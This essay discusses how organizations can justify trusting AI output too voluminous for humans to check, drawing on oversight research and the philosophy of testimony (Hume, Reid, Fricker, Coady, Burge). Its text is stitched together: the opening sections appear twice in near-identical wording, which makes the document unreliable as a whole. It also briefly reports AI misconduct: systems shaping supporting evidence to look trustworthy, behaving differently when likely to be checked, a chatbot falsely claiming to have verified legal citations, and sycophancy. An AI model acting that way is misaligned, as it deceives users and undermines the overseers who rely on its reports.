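# Justifying trust in AI output too voluminous for humans to check

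## When AI produces more than people can check

AI systems now write more reports, software and mathematical proofs than their users can check. An organization that relies on this output relies mostly on material nobody there has looked at, and it is not obvious what makes that reasonable. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since David Hume and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, because people accept most of what they believe on the word of others and confirm little of it. Engineers and regulators came to the problem more recently, out of a practical concern about how much a human reviewer can read.

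Imagine an office that receives 100,000 AI-written case summaries a month. Each summary condenses a file of forms, letters and reports into a page, and an official decides the case from that page. Checking a summary means comparing it with the file, and the office can do this for 300 summaries a month. Officials use the other 99,700 unchecked. If the 300 turn out fine, what would justify relying on the rest?

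Checking output here means verifying it against something other than the system's own claims. This restriction matters because AI output often comes with supporting material, such as citations, test results and logs. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, warn that the system under review can shape this material to look trustworthy. A summary that cites pages in a file, for example, is unchecked until someone compares it with those pages.

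The office is invented, but some real organizations are in roughly its position. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the AI company uses its own model, Claude, reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that went in, and the company says human code review "has become a new bottleneck". Anthropic cautions that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. The count is a less misleading measure of the burden on reviewers, since somebody has to read a line whether or not it was worth writing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance at a software firm, where proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold.

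Patent offices may be the next to receive more AI-assisted work than they can check. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) notes that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, which is plausible, but a count of AI-drafted applications would be stronger evidence.

### Volume and difficulty

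People may be unable to check what an AI system produces because there is too much of it or because it is too difficult to judge, and discussions of AI oversight often conflate these problems. An office has a problem of volume when any official could check any one of its AI-written summaries, but there are too many to check them all. A problem of difficulty arises when no available person could judge even one output, however long they had. This can happen without a problem of volume, as when a hospital has a single AI-written treatment plan that none of its doctors can evaluate.

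Some definitions of scalable oversight lean toward the problem of volume and others toward difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes one of each. The first, from 2016, concerns making good use of limited human oversight when training an AI system, which could apply to easy work as well as hard. The second, from 2022, is about difficulty, since it concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues think volume will overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds expert understanding, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes. Their evidence comes from software, where volume does seem likely to become a problem first, but this may not hold in fields that produce a small amount of very hard work.

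Naito gives the volume problem a simple form. Let *V* be the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* the time a reviewer needs for each at the required depth, and *C* the reviewing time available. Substantive review of everything is possible only if

$$V \times L \le C.$$

If a check takes half an hour, the office's 300 checks use 150 hours a month, about one full-time reader. Checking all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, or more than 300 such readers. Hiring them would help for a while. But the load in Naito's model compounds, so if it grows 30 percent a year and nothing else changes, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overflow by only 2.6 years. Most organizations also had no reviewers to spare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats it as normal for large software projects to have been short of review capacity before AI agents began proposing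 changes.

The share of output that gets checked doesn't measure the quality of the whole. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model of how AI changes the demand for labor, includes a formula for this share. If machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the remainder, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. According to the paper, this describes a limit on capacity and leaves open how often the unchecked output is wrong. The office's share is 0.3 percent, and its summaries could be excellent or dreadful at that share or at 60 percent.

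Large volumes are even harder to check when the individual items are difficult to judge. Each check takes longer and fewer people can do it, so the same budget covers a smaller sample. Even ordinary prose poses some of this difficulty. Naito points out that someone reading a thermometer knows in advance that the number is a temperature, while a reader of AI-generated text must first work out whether a passage is a factual report, an inference or an opinion to know which standard to apply. Difficulty also makes the checks less reliable. If the office's reader misses one error in three because the medical reports are hard to follow, then "300 checked, none wrong" is weaker evidence than it appears. If nobody can judge any of the items, there is no checked sample to generalize from.

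### Three things one might want to justify

The question "Can we trust the summaries?" is ambiguous, and much of the argument about AI oversight depends on which meaning people have in mind.

A claimant whose benefits depend on one summary wants to know whether that summary is right. The head of the office, deciding whether to renew the supplier's contract, wants to know whether the error rate (the share of outputs that are wrong) is low enough. Someone who must vouch for the whole month's batch wants to know that it contains no serious error. This last requirement is normal for a long proof, where one false step can invalidate the proof, and for a program in which one bad line can expose everybody's records, though it may seem excessive for case summaries.

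Good evidence about the error rate does not settle the claimant's question. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) provides a case close to the imaginary office. It used data from an AI system that reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, in 28 categories. Human annotators had labeled 81 notes in every category, which gave 2,268 comparisons, and the system agreed with them 88 percent of the time. Agreement within individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. Someone who knows that an entry comes from the worst category would be wrong to place 88 percent confidence in it, and someone who has only the overall figure cannot tell whether their entry comes from a category like that.

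A low error rate gives even less assurance about the batch as a whole. One serious error per 10,000 summaries would be a good rate, but each month's 100,000 summaries would still contain about ten. The office also cannot conclude that the whole batch is correct because it is confident in each summary. A careful author may have good reason to believe each sentence in a long book and still expect the book to contain a mistake.

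So the three beliefs need different evidence. Checking a few hundred items is best suited to supporting the one about the error rate, which is also, I suspect inevitably, the one that organizations report.

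## When AI produces more than people can check

AI systems now write more reports, software and mathematical proofs than the people who use them can check. An organization that relies on this output relies mostly on material nobody there has looked at, and it is not obvious why that is reasonable. Philosophers have debated a similar problem since David Hume and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, because most of what people believe comes from what others tell them, and few have confirmed much of it. Engineers and regulators came to the problem more recently, through a practical concern about how much a human reviewer can read.

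Suppose an office receives 100,000 AI-written case summaries a month. Each summary condenses a file of forms, letters and reports into a page, and an official decides the case from that page. Checking a summary means comparing it with the file, and the office can do this for only 300 summaries a month. Officials rely on the other 99,700 unchecked. If the 300 turn out to be fine, what would justify relying on the rest?

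Checking here means that somebody verifies the output against something other than what the system says about it. Independent evidence is needed because AI output often comes with its own supporting material, such as citations, test results and logs. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, warn that the system under review can shape this material to look trustworthy. Even a summary full of page references to the file remains unchecked until someone reads those pages.

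The office is invented, but some real organizations are in roughly its position. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how it uses its own AI model, Claude, reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added, and human code review had "become a new bottleneck". Anthropic cautions that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. The count is less misleading as a measure of the burden on reviewers, since somebody has to read each line whether or not it is useful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar strain at a software firm where proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold.

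Patent offices may be the next to receive more AI-assisted work than they can check. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) notes that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, which is plausible, but a count of AI-drafted applications would be stronger evidence.

### Volume and difficulty

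People may be unable to check what an AI system produces because there is too much of it or because it is too difficult to judge, and discussions of AI oversight often fail to distinguish these problems. The office has a problem of volume, since any official could check any one of the summaries, but there are too many to check them all. A problem of difficulty arises when no available person could judge even one output, however long they had. A hospital has this problem if none of its doctors can evaluate an AI-written treatment plan, even if it is the only plan they have to check.

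Definitions of scalable oversight tend to emphasize either the volume of AI output or its difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives an example of each. A 2016 definition concerns making good use of limited human oversight when training an AI system, which could apply to easy work as well as hard. A 2022 definition concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, so it is about difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues think volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds expert understanding, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes. Their evidence comes from software, where volume does seem to become a problem first, but this may not hold in fields where there is little work to check and it is very hard.

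Naito gives the volume problem a simple form. Let *V* be the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* the time a reviewer needs for each at the required depth, and *C* the reviewing time available. Substantive review of everything is possible only if

$$V \times L \le C.$$

If a check takes half an hour, the office's 300 checks take 150 hours a month, about one full-time reader's work. Checking all 100,000 would take 50,000 hours, or more than 300 such readers. Hiring would help only temporarily, because the load in Naito's model compounds. If it grows 30 percent a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the reviewers postpones the overflow by only 2.6 years. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, treats a shortage of review capacity as normal for large software projects even before AI agents began proposing changes.

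The proportion of work that gets checked does not measure the quality of the whole. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model of how AI changes the demand for labor, includes a formula for this share. If machines can do a fifth of the checking, and people have time for half of the remainder, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. The paper explicitly describes this as a limit on capacity and leaves open how often the unchecked output is wrong. The office's summaries could therefore be excellent even though its share is 0.3 percent, and work with a 60 percent share could be dreadful.

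The office already has too much output to check, and the problem would be worse if the output were also hard to judge. The harder an item is to judge, the longer each check takes and the fewer people can do it, so the same budget buys a smaller sample. Even ordinary prose adds some of this difficulty. Naito points out that someone reading a thermometer knows in advance that the number is a temperature, while a reader of AI-generated text must first work out whether a passage is a factual report, an inference or an opinion, and so which standard to hold it to. Readers can also miss errors in difficult items. If the office's reader misses one error in three because the medical reports are hard to follow, then "300 checked, none wrong" is weaker evidence than it appears. If nobody can judge any of the items, there is no checked sample to generalize from.

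### Three things one might want to justify

The question "Can we trust the summaries?" is ambiguous, and much of the argument about AI oversight depends on which meaning people have in mind.

A claimant whose benefits depend on one summary wants to know whether that summary is right. The head of the office, deciding whether to renew the supplier's contract, wants to know whether the error rate (the share of outputs that are wrong) is low enough. Someone who must vouch for the month's whole batch wants to know that it contains no serious error. That last standard is normal for a long proof, where one false step can invalidate it, and for a program in which one bad line can expose everybody's records, though it may sound excessive for case summaries.

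Good evidence about the overall error rate does not settle the claimant's question. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a case much like the imaginary office. It used data from an AI system that reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, in 28 categories. Human annotators had labeled 81 notes in every category, which gave 2,268 comparisons, and the system agreed with them 88 percent of the time. Accuracy ranged from 58 percent to 100 percent across categories. Someone who knows that an entry comes from the worst category should be less than 88 percent confident in it, but someone who has only the overall figure cannot tell whether their entry is one of the less reliable ones.

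A low error rate is even weaker grounds for trusting the batch as a whole. Even a good rate, such as one serious error per 10,000 summaries, would leave about ten serious errors in each month's 100,000. The office also cannot become confident in the whole batch by adding up its confidence in each summary. A careful author may have good reason to believe each sentence in a long book and still expect the book to contain a mistake somewhere. A check of a few hundred items is best suited to estimating the error rate, and less suited to justifying trust in a particular summary or in the whole batch.

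### Testimony, justification, defeaters and oversight

In philosophy, testimony is what a source says when a hearer takes it as a reason for belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, it happens whenever one person tells another something. For example, a man tells a friend that he has a puppy, and the friend now believes that there is a puppy.

Whether AI output counts as testimony is in dispute. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people already treat it as testimony. People ask only whether a thermometer is calibrated, but they challenge what an informant says, accept retractions and get annoyed at evasions. The paper finds that people have these reactions to AI systems too. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that a language model inherits the products of testimony by learning from text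 people wrote to tell each other things, but does not take responsibility for its output as a speaker normally would. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the first describes how hearers behave and the second is about what a speaker must be.

A belief is justified when it is reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. A traveler who reads on the timetable that the bus leaves at ten past, not knowing that the company cancelled it an hour ago, is justified in believing something false. The office could likewise be justified in relying on a summary that happens to be wrong, or could rely without justification on one that happens to be right.

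A defeater is a reason to think that a particular report is false or that its source is unreliable. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of someone who puts a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar" in their coffee and learns from the taste that the label was wrong and the bowl held salt. Other defeaters only remove the grounds for a belief. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a person sees a widget that looks blue, then learns that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may still be blue, but its look no longer gives much reason to think so. In the office, a letter in the file that contradicts the summary would be a defeater of the first kind, and news that the AI system had been reading badly scanned files all week would be one of the second kind. Further evidence can defeat a defeater,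 for instance if the bad scans turn out to have come from another office. Philosophers call the defeaters that still stand *undefeated*.

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system's output and have the power to reject or correct it. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal can oversee a learner in this way because there is only one car to watch. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires that people be able to monitor how high-risk systems operate, and to detect and deal with anomalies. Naito observes that rules like this presuppose that overseers can scrutinize what they approve.

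### What a hearer needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the two classic answers to when we should believe what people tell us.

Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a report only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the source reliable, those reasons do not themselves rest on testimony, and there is no unanswered reason to doubt the report. Global reductionists require reasons to trust testimony in general, while local reductionists require reasons to trust this source on this subject and occasion.

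Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a source says unless there is an undefeated defeater. The hearer does not have to check first, although some non-reductionists add that the hearer must watch for signs of trouble.

The encyclopedia contrasts two people who report last night's score. One is a friend known to be a highly reliable sports reporter, and nearly everyone agrees that it is fine to believe her. The other is a stranger the hearer knows nothing about. A non-reductionist can accept the stranger's report as it stands, while a reductionist wants further evidence. An AI system newly installed in the office is in some ways like the stranger, but it will make 100,000 reports by the end of the month.

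The dispute over whether AI output is testimony matters more to non-reductionists than to reductionists. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), which asks whether AI systems can make assertions at all, points out that the two sides disagree about what must be true of hearers, not about what a speaker must be. A reductionist can therefore leave open whether the machine counts as a speaker, and would trust it for the same general kind of reason we trust a thermometer, which is that somebody has compared its readings with the facts. For a non-reductionist, the right to believe without checking applies to what speakers tell us, so someone has to show that it extends to the summaries.

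### Four positions and four questions

In the office's case, reductionists hold that trust in the 99,700 unchecked summaries must rest on the 300 that were checked, perhaps along with checks from earlier months. Non-reductionists hold that officials may rely on a summary until they have reason to doubt it, so checking serves mainly to find such reasons. A third view bases trust less on what officials have verified and more on how the system works, in particular on whether it reliably gives true outputs or, more strictly, could not easily have gone wrong. Skeptics about the reviewers argue that human review at this volume is only nominal, and that signing an unread summary makes an official accountable on paper but gives no added reason to believe the summary.

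Four questions divide these positions.

- **Is the base of checked cases too small?** Critics of reductionism have long objected that nobody has checked enough reports to infer that the rest are reliable. The office has checked three in a thousand, and an ordinary person has probably done worse with the human testimony they live by.
- **What can a sample show?** Three hundred clean checks are evidence about the error rate. How much they support belief in one particular summary, or in a whole batch free of serious error, is a further matter.
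- **Do the unchecked outputs resemble the checked ones?** The 300 may have come from the thinner files, or from a month before the supplier updated the model. An AI system might also behave differently when it is likely to face a check.
- **Can machines do the checking?** A second AI system could compare all 100,000 summaries with their files. The office would then need a reason to rely on the second system, and it still has time for only 300 checks.

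## The view that trust must rest on checked cases

Reductionists would base the office's trust in its unchecked summaries on the ones it has checked. The idea that trust needs support from experience goes back to Hume's 1748 chapter *Of Miracles*. Hume argues that people believe witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts, which nobody could have worked out without experience. If experience had not taught us that people remember fairly well, are inclined to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying, he writes, "we should never repose the least confidence in human testimony".

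This makes trust a matter of degree. Hume says that a hundred cases for a conclusion and fifty against it leave us doubtful, while a hundred for and one against give us fairly strong assurance. Trust also becomes specific, because it depends on how often we have seen a particular kind of report match a particular kind of fact. Witnesses deserve less belief when they contradict each other, have a stake in the matter, or report something very unusual. In the last case, our experience of witnesses conflicts with our experience of the world.

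An AI system that is accurate overall can still be unreliable when it reports something unusual. Suppose that one file in 1,000 shows that the claimant has a second job. The system reports the job in 99 percent of those files, but it also reports one in 1 percent of the other files. In a month of 100,000 summaries, the office gets 99 correct reports of a second job and 999 false ones. An official who believes such a report will be wrong about ten times in eleven, even though the system is right about second jobs in 99 percent of files. An office that followed Hume would want a record of how reports of second jobs turn out, as well as a record for summaries in general.

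### From testimony in general to one source

Modern reductionists turn Hume's idea into a condition on the hearer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Positive Reasons. A hearer is justified in believing a report if and only if she has no undefeated defeater and has positive reasons to think the report reliable, and those reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony. This last requirement causes most of the trouble. The head of the office cannot meet it by citing the supplier's brochure, and perhaps not by citing the word of her own staff.

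The condition leaves open what the reasons must be about. For a global reductionist, they concern testimony as a whole. Someone whose friend mentions a new puppy would reason like this:

1. My friend said that he got a puppy.
2. Most of what people say is true.
3. So my friend got a puppy.

A local reductionist replaces step 2 with the claim that the friend usually tells the truth, at least about pets and in conversations like this one.

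Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, defends the local version and gives up on the global one. She thinks it hopeless to establish step 2 without relying on testimony, since children acquire their language and much of their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. But she also thinks nobody needs to establish it, because testimony is "a rag-bag category" as a guide to truth. Even if most people are truthful, a particular speaker may be doubtful on a particular occasion. We can also expect a notoriously inaccurate person to be right about what they had for breakfast, however reliable testimony is in general.

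AI output is at least as mixed. A claim such as "AI output is 95 percent accurate" would average over different systems and jobs, so it would be almost no help to the office in judging its summaries. Even one system's performance can vary widely within one set of documents, as it did across categories for the system that read clinical notes. The local version suits AI better because it requires evidence about a particular system doing a particular kind of task.

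An official in the office might reason as follows:

1. According to the summary, which version 4 of the system wrote, this claimant stopped work in March.
2. When staff compared earlier summaries with their files, 98 percent of the employment dates were correct. Version 4 wrote those summaries too, from the same kind of file and under the same instructions.
3. Nobody has noticed anything that sets this file or this summary apart from those.
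4. So the file very probably gives March as the date.

Step 3 covers defeaters. The conclusion is only about what the file says, and whether the file is right that the claimant stopped work in March depends on whoever filled in the form. The percentage in step 2 must be higher when the stakes are higher. Fricker observes that people are less ready to accept a claim unchecked when a lot depends on it.

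On Fricker's account, a speaker is trustworthy on an occasion if she is sincere and competent, where competence means that if she sincerely asserted the claim, it would be true. A record like this is some evidence of trustworthiness, but Fricker would base trust in a person mainly on an understanding of why the person made the assertion. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which had always been fed but did not know that its feeder planned to kill it. With people, hearers get much of this understanding from ordinary psychology, and they also pick up signs of insincerity in a speaker's manner.

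The office cannot draw on a psychology of its AI system as familiar as the one it has for people, so it must rely more on the system's record. The lack of signs of insincerity may not matter much. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from research on lie detection that Fricker overestimates the benefits of monitoring speakers and the dangers of trusting them blindly. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, are more concerned with the loss of sincerity itself. They hold that testimony makes sense only among people bound by social norms, and that we can rely on machines but cannot trust them. A reductionist can agree, because the office only needs to rely on the system.

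### Checking reports against other reports

An older objection, separate from whether 300 checks are enough, is that checking testimony tends to involve more testimony. If I ask Bill whether Alice tells the truth, I then have to ask Carly whether Bill does, and sooner or later I either come back to Alice or need yet another person. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady used this circularity problem against global reductionism.

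Fricker replies that the evidence for a speaker's reliability must be independent of that speaker, but need not be independent of everyone. Bill's word can support Alice's if he didn't get his information from her. This seems right as an account of how people sensibly check things, but it gives up part of the Positive Reasons condition, which excludes reasons that rest on anybody's testimony. Fricker can accept that because she thinks we can only assess a belief from within a body of beliefs that came partly from testimony, but a stricter reductionist cannot use her reply.

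The stricter view would leave almost nobody justified in trusting an AI system. Evaluators score a system by comparing its output with reference answers they treat as correct, and these are mostly testimony too. The annotators who labeled the clinical notes relied on what clinicians had written, and the clinicians would often have had only the patient's word for something like housing. The system's score therefore measures how often its output matched the annotators' reading of what the clinicians wrote.

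The office's checks work similarly. A reader compares summaries with files, and the head of the office takes the reader's word for the result. On the strict view, the head would have to compare them herself. By Fricker's standard, she can rely on the reader as long as the reader's verdicts do not depend on the AI system's account. Checking software requires less reliance on others, because anyone can run a program and see whether it crashes, but someone still has to say what the program was supposed to do.

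Fricker's standard is easy to break by accident. If the reader studies the summary before skimming the file for confirmation, the summary influences how they check it. The same happens if someone uses the system to draft the reference answers.

Human mistakes in the reference answers also distort the result. Take yes-or-no questions on which the system is wrong at a rate *e* and the reference answers at a rate *r*. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so if their errors are independent, the rate of disagreement is

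$$d = e(1-r) + r(1-e).$$

If a system is wrong 2 percent of the time and the reference answers are wrong 5 percent of the time, *d* is 6.8 percent. An evaluator who took the reference answers as correct would estimate the system's error rate at more than three times its true value. Shared mistakes make the system look better than it is. If the system and the annotators were wrong about exactly the same 5 percent of questions, the evaluation would find no errors.

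### Children and strangers

A small child is surely justified in believing her father when he says there is milk in the fridge. Yet she has not checked many of her parents' statements and may be unable to think about reliability at all. If reductionism is correct, it seems she cannot be justified in believing anything they tell her.

Lackey (2005), in *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection*, replies that a version of this objection applies equally to non-reductionists, who also say that a hearer must have no undefeated defeaters. Iizuka (2024), in *Implications for the Testimonial Reductionism/Anti-Reductionism Debate from Psychological Studies of Selective Trust*, explains the reply with a comparison. A child who cannot weigh reasons for doubt gets no credit for having none, just as someone who cannot lie deserves no moral credit for never lying. But Lackey's reply doesn't remove the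 original objection, and Iizuka points out that reductionists still have to answer both versions.

Psychologists have also questioned whether children are so undiscerning. In a typical experiment, two people make conflicting claims about what an object is called or what it does, and the experimenters see which person the child believes. From about age three, children take account of who has been accurate and who has expertise. *Entitled to Trust?* similarly describes children as inclined to trust, but responsive to signs of unreliability and to positive reasons for belief. Iizuka warns that this shows only that children are sensitive to reasons, not that they can reason about accuracy or explain a choice. Graham (2018), in *Formulating reductionism about testimonial warrant and the challenge from childhood testimony*, thinks that neither Lackey's argument nor the experiments save reductionism.

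The objection probably shows that not every hearer needs positive reasons. Some philosophers accept this and require such reasons only of adults, a concession the office can accept. The office is most like the child when it installs a new system that has no record there, but unlike the child, it can test the system on last year's files before relying on it.

Adults may lack positive reasons too. A traveler newly arrived in a country asks a stranger for directions, and the stranger says the hotel is three blocks down the road. The traveler seems justified in believing this, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Kenyon (2013) answers in *The Informational Richness of Testimonial Contexts* that such cases seem poor in information only because philosophers describe them so briefly.

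Gelfert (2019), in *Beyond the 'Null Setting'*, describes how Kenyon applied this to an example of Coady's. A customer rings the telephone company, and an anonymous voice says the bill is $165. Coady believed the voice without considering whether the speaker was reliable, and took this to be typical of how we learn from others. But the customer chose to ring the telephone company, so the speaker is someone whose job is to know about bills, and it hardly matters that they gave no name. Fricker claims the same example for her own side, as a case of unconscious monitoring. Gelfert concludes that people fill in the missing details of these stories from their own experience, so the stories don't settle the dispute.

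Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, goes further than Kenyon and argues that hearers cannot help drawing on background information whenever they believe a report. But Smith does not claim that their beliefs need this information to be justified. A non-reductionist could grant that the traveler knows a good deal about strangers and still think the traveler's belief would be justified without that knowledge. Kenyon's reply therefore shows that reductionists can explain the case of the stranger, but not that their explanation is correct.

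The reply also helps less with AI than with people. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony lists what hearers know even about strangers, for instance that most people are raised to be honest, seldom gain anything by lying, and risk their reputations if they do. Most of the list concerns human beings. An official can still reject a wildly implausible summary, and the AI's supplier has a reputation to protect. But the official lacks much of the context that lets the traveler manage without checking. Anyone who accepts Kenyon's reply should therefore want to check a new AI system more thoroughly than a new colleague.

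### Magnus on chatbots

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, examines five ways people decide whether to believe a source and finds that none works well for a chatbot. He concludes that nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly, which is consistent with reductionism. However, his trials used ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and some of his arguments hold up better today than others.

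**Authority.** People believe sources that are established as authorities. Magnus argues that a chatbot could never be one, because it models how people talk but has no independent model of what they are talking about. He mentions two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no way to search. This argument has aged worst, because AI systems in 2026 can search a database and open the opinion they cite, though they may still misreport it. The argument was also doubtful on Hume's principles, by which only experience can show whether a source's reports match the facts. A thermometer, for example, can be reliable even though it has no model of the weather.

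Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people usually learn the language and the knowledge together. Chatbots learn to produce the language whether or not the content is correct. This is as true in 2026 as it was in 2023, since a better system can still make its mistakes in polished prose.

**Plausibility.** Magnus thinks implausible content is a good reason to reject what a chatbot says. ChatGPT once told him that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, a mistake that readers can spot from the name alone. But he denies that plausible content is a reason to believe a chatbot, because a chatbot cannot distinguish asserting something from guessing. The office could test whether this is true of a current system by counting whether the entries the system marks as uncertain are wrong more often than the others.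 Plausibility would still not be a reason to believe an entry, because an incorrect but ordinary date looks just like a correct one.

**Calibration**, as Magnus uses the term, means testing a source on questions whose answers you know and then trusting it on others. This makes sense with a human expert, because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where yours did. But Magnus thinks a chatbot's success on one topic is little indication of how it will do on the next. ChatGPT could give a pretty good account of the argument from inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, and then get the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis flatly wrong.

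Reductionists most need to answer this part of his argument, because calibration is an inference from a track record. In his example, the inference failed when he moved from a famous topic to an obscure one. The office wants to generalize from some case files to others of the same kind, and it does not choose which files to check based on what its staff already know. Magnus has given a good reason for keeping the inference local, but he has not shown that it fails when the checked and unchecked tasks are alike.

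**Sampling**, as Magnus uses the word, means consulting several sources and believing what they agree on. He thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little, and that a person who also consults traditional sources might as well skip the chatbot. This objection holds for any single summary, since an official who has read the whole file doesn't need the summary. It matters less for the office as a whole, which reads 300 files to learn something about the other 99,700.

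Magnus also doubts that an accuracy figure for a chatbot makes sense, because chatbots differ from one another, their answers depend on the topic and wording of the question, and companies change them between uses. The office avoids most of these difficulties by using one system for one task with fixed instructions, but it cannot avoid the supplier's updates. Once version 5 replaces version 4, the official's 98 percent figure applies to a system that no longer writes the summaries.

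## The view that we may trust unless we have reason to doubt

A non-reductionist would be less troubled by the switch to version 5. On this view, officials may believe a summary unless they have a reason to doubt it, so they never needed a track record for version 4 and don't need one for its successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Presumptive Right. The view is attractive to the office because officials have this right before they check anything, however much output there is.

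But philosophers developed the view with human speakers in mind, and some of their arguments depend on this more than others.

### Reid's two principles

Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister and professor, thought Hume had misunderstood where trust comes from. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid attributes two matching dispositions to human nature. Speakers tend to tell the truth, so even liars say far more true things than false ones. Hearers have "a disposition to confide in the veracity of others", which Reid calls the principle of credulity.

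Reid's evidence is that children trust so readily. If people learned to trust from experience, as Hume says, trust would grow with experience, and small children would be the most suspicious people. In fact they start out believing nearly everything, and experience mostly teaches them when to doubt. The experiments on selective trust complicate this only a little, since three-year-olds who prefer accurate speakers may still have trusted everyone at first.

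Reid also compares testimony with perception. We believe what we see without first establishing that our eyes are reliable, and we learn later about exceptions such as mirages. Any test of the senses would have to use the senses. If this is reasonable, it seems arbitrary to hold what other people tell us to a stricter standard.

The argument needs both dispositions, because a tendency to believe people would often mislead us if they were habitual liars. The hearer's disposition to believe carries over to AI, perhaps too strongly. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, worries that the ELIZA effect, people's habit of projecting human characteristics onto a computer program, might keep them from applying the right kind of caution. The speaker's disposition to tell the truth is harder to find in AI. Developers can train a system to be accurate, and this may work as well as natural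 honesty, but training can also produce other tendencies. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, gives the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Reid thought we could take a tendency toward truth for granted in people, but somebody has to check whether an AI system has one.

### Coady's argument from language

C. A. J. Coady, who also attacked Hume's evidence that testimony is reliable, argues in *Testimony* (1992) that reports could not be mostly false. Suppose explorers meet Martians whose reports bear no relation to the facts. The explorers think a certain sound means "there is a tree in the garden", but Martians make it whether or not there is a tree, and the same is true of all their other sounds. The explorers then have no grounds for translating the sound that way. Martian children could not learn what the words mean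 either, because the adults teaching them would use the words at random. Coady concludes that such a community would not be making reports at all.

This is a good argument against the idea that everything people say might be false, but a weaker argument that most of it is true. Children learn words largely from simple remarks about things they can see, such as milk and dogs. Adults could be truthful about those things and very unreliable about medicine, history and their neighbors, and children would still learn the language.

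Coady's argument gives even less reason to trust machines. The meanings of English words depend on how people use them, so a machine could produce false sentences indefinitely and they would still be intelligible. A simple program that picked names, dates and employers at random could write clear summaries that were nearly all wrong. Language models can also produce falsehoods, even though they learn from human text, which Coady argues cannot be entirely false. A model trained on a million correct birth dates can still give a believable wrong one for somebody missing from its training data.

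### Burge's argument from reason

Tyler Burge defends a default right that depends less on human nature. Under his Acceptance Principle, we are entitled to accept anything we understand that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He uses "entitlement" to mean a right to believe something, even if the believer cannot explain or recognize that right. An official could therefore be entitled to believe the summaries without any idea why they deserve belief.

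Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, sets out the argument for the principle like this:

1. Intelligibility is a sign that the source is rational.
2. Rationality is a sign that what the source says is true.
3. So intelligibility is a sign of truth.

These signs can sometimes mislead, which is why the principle makes an exception when there are stronger reasons for doubt. Step 2 is surprising because lying is often rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar may be acting sensibly but works against that function, and hearers can presume that a speaker isn't lying until something suggests otherwise.

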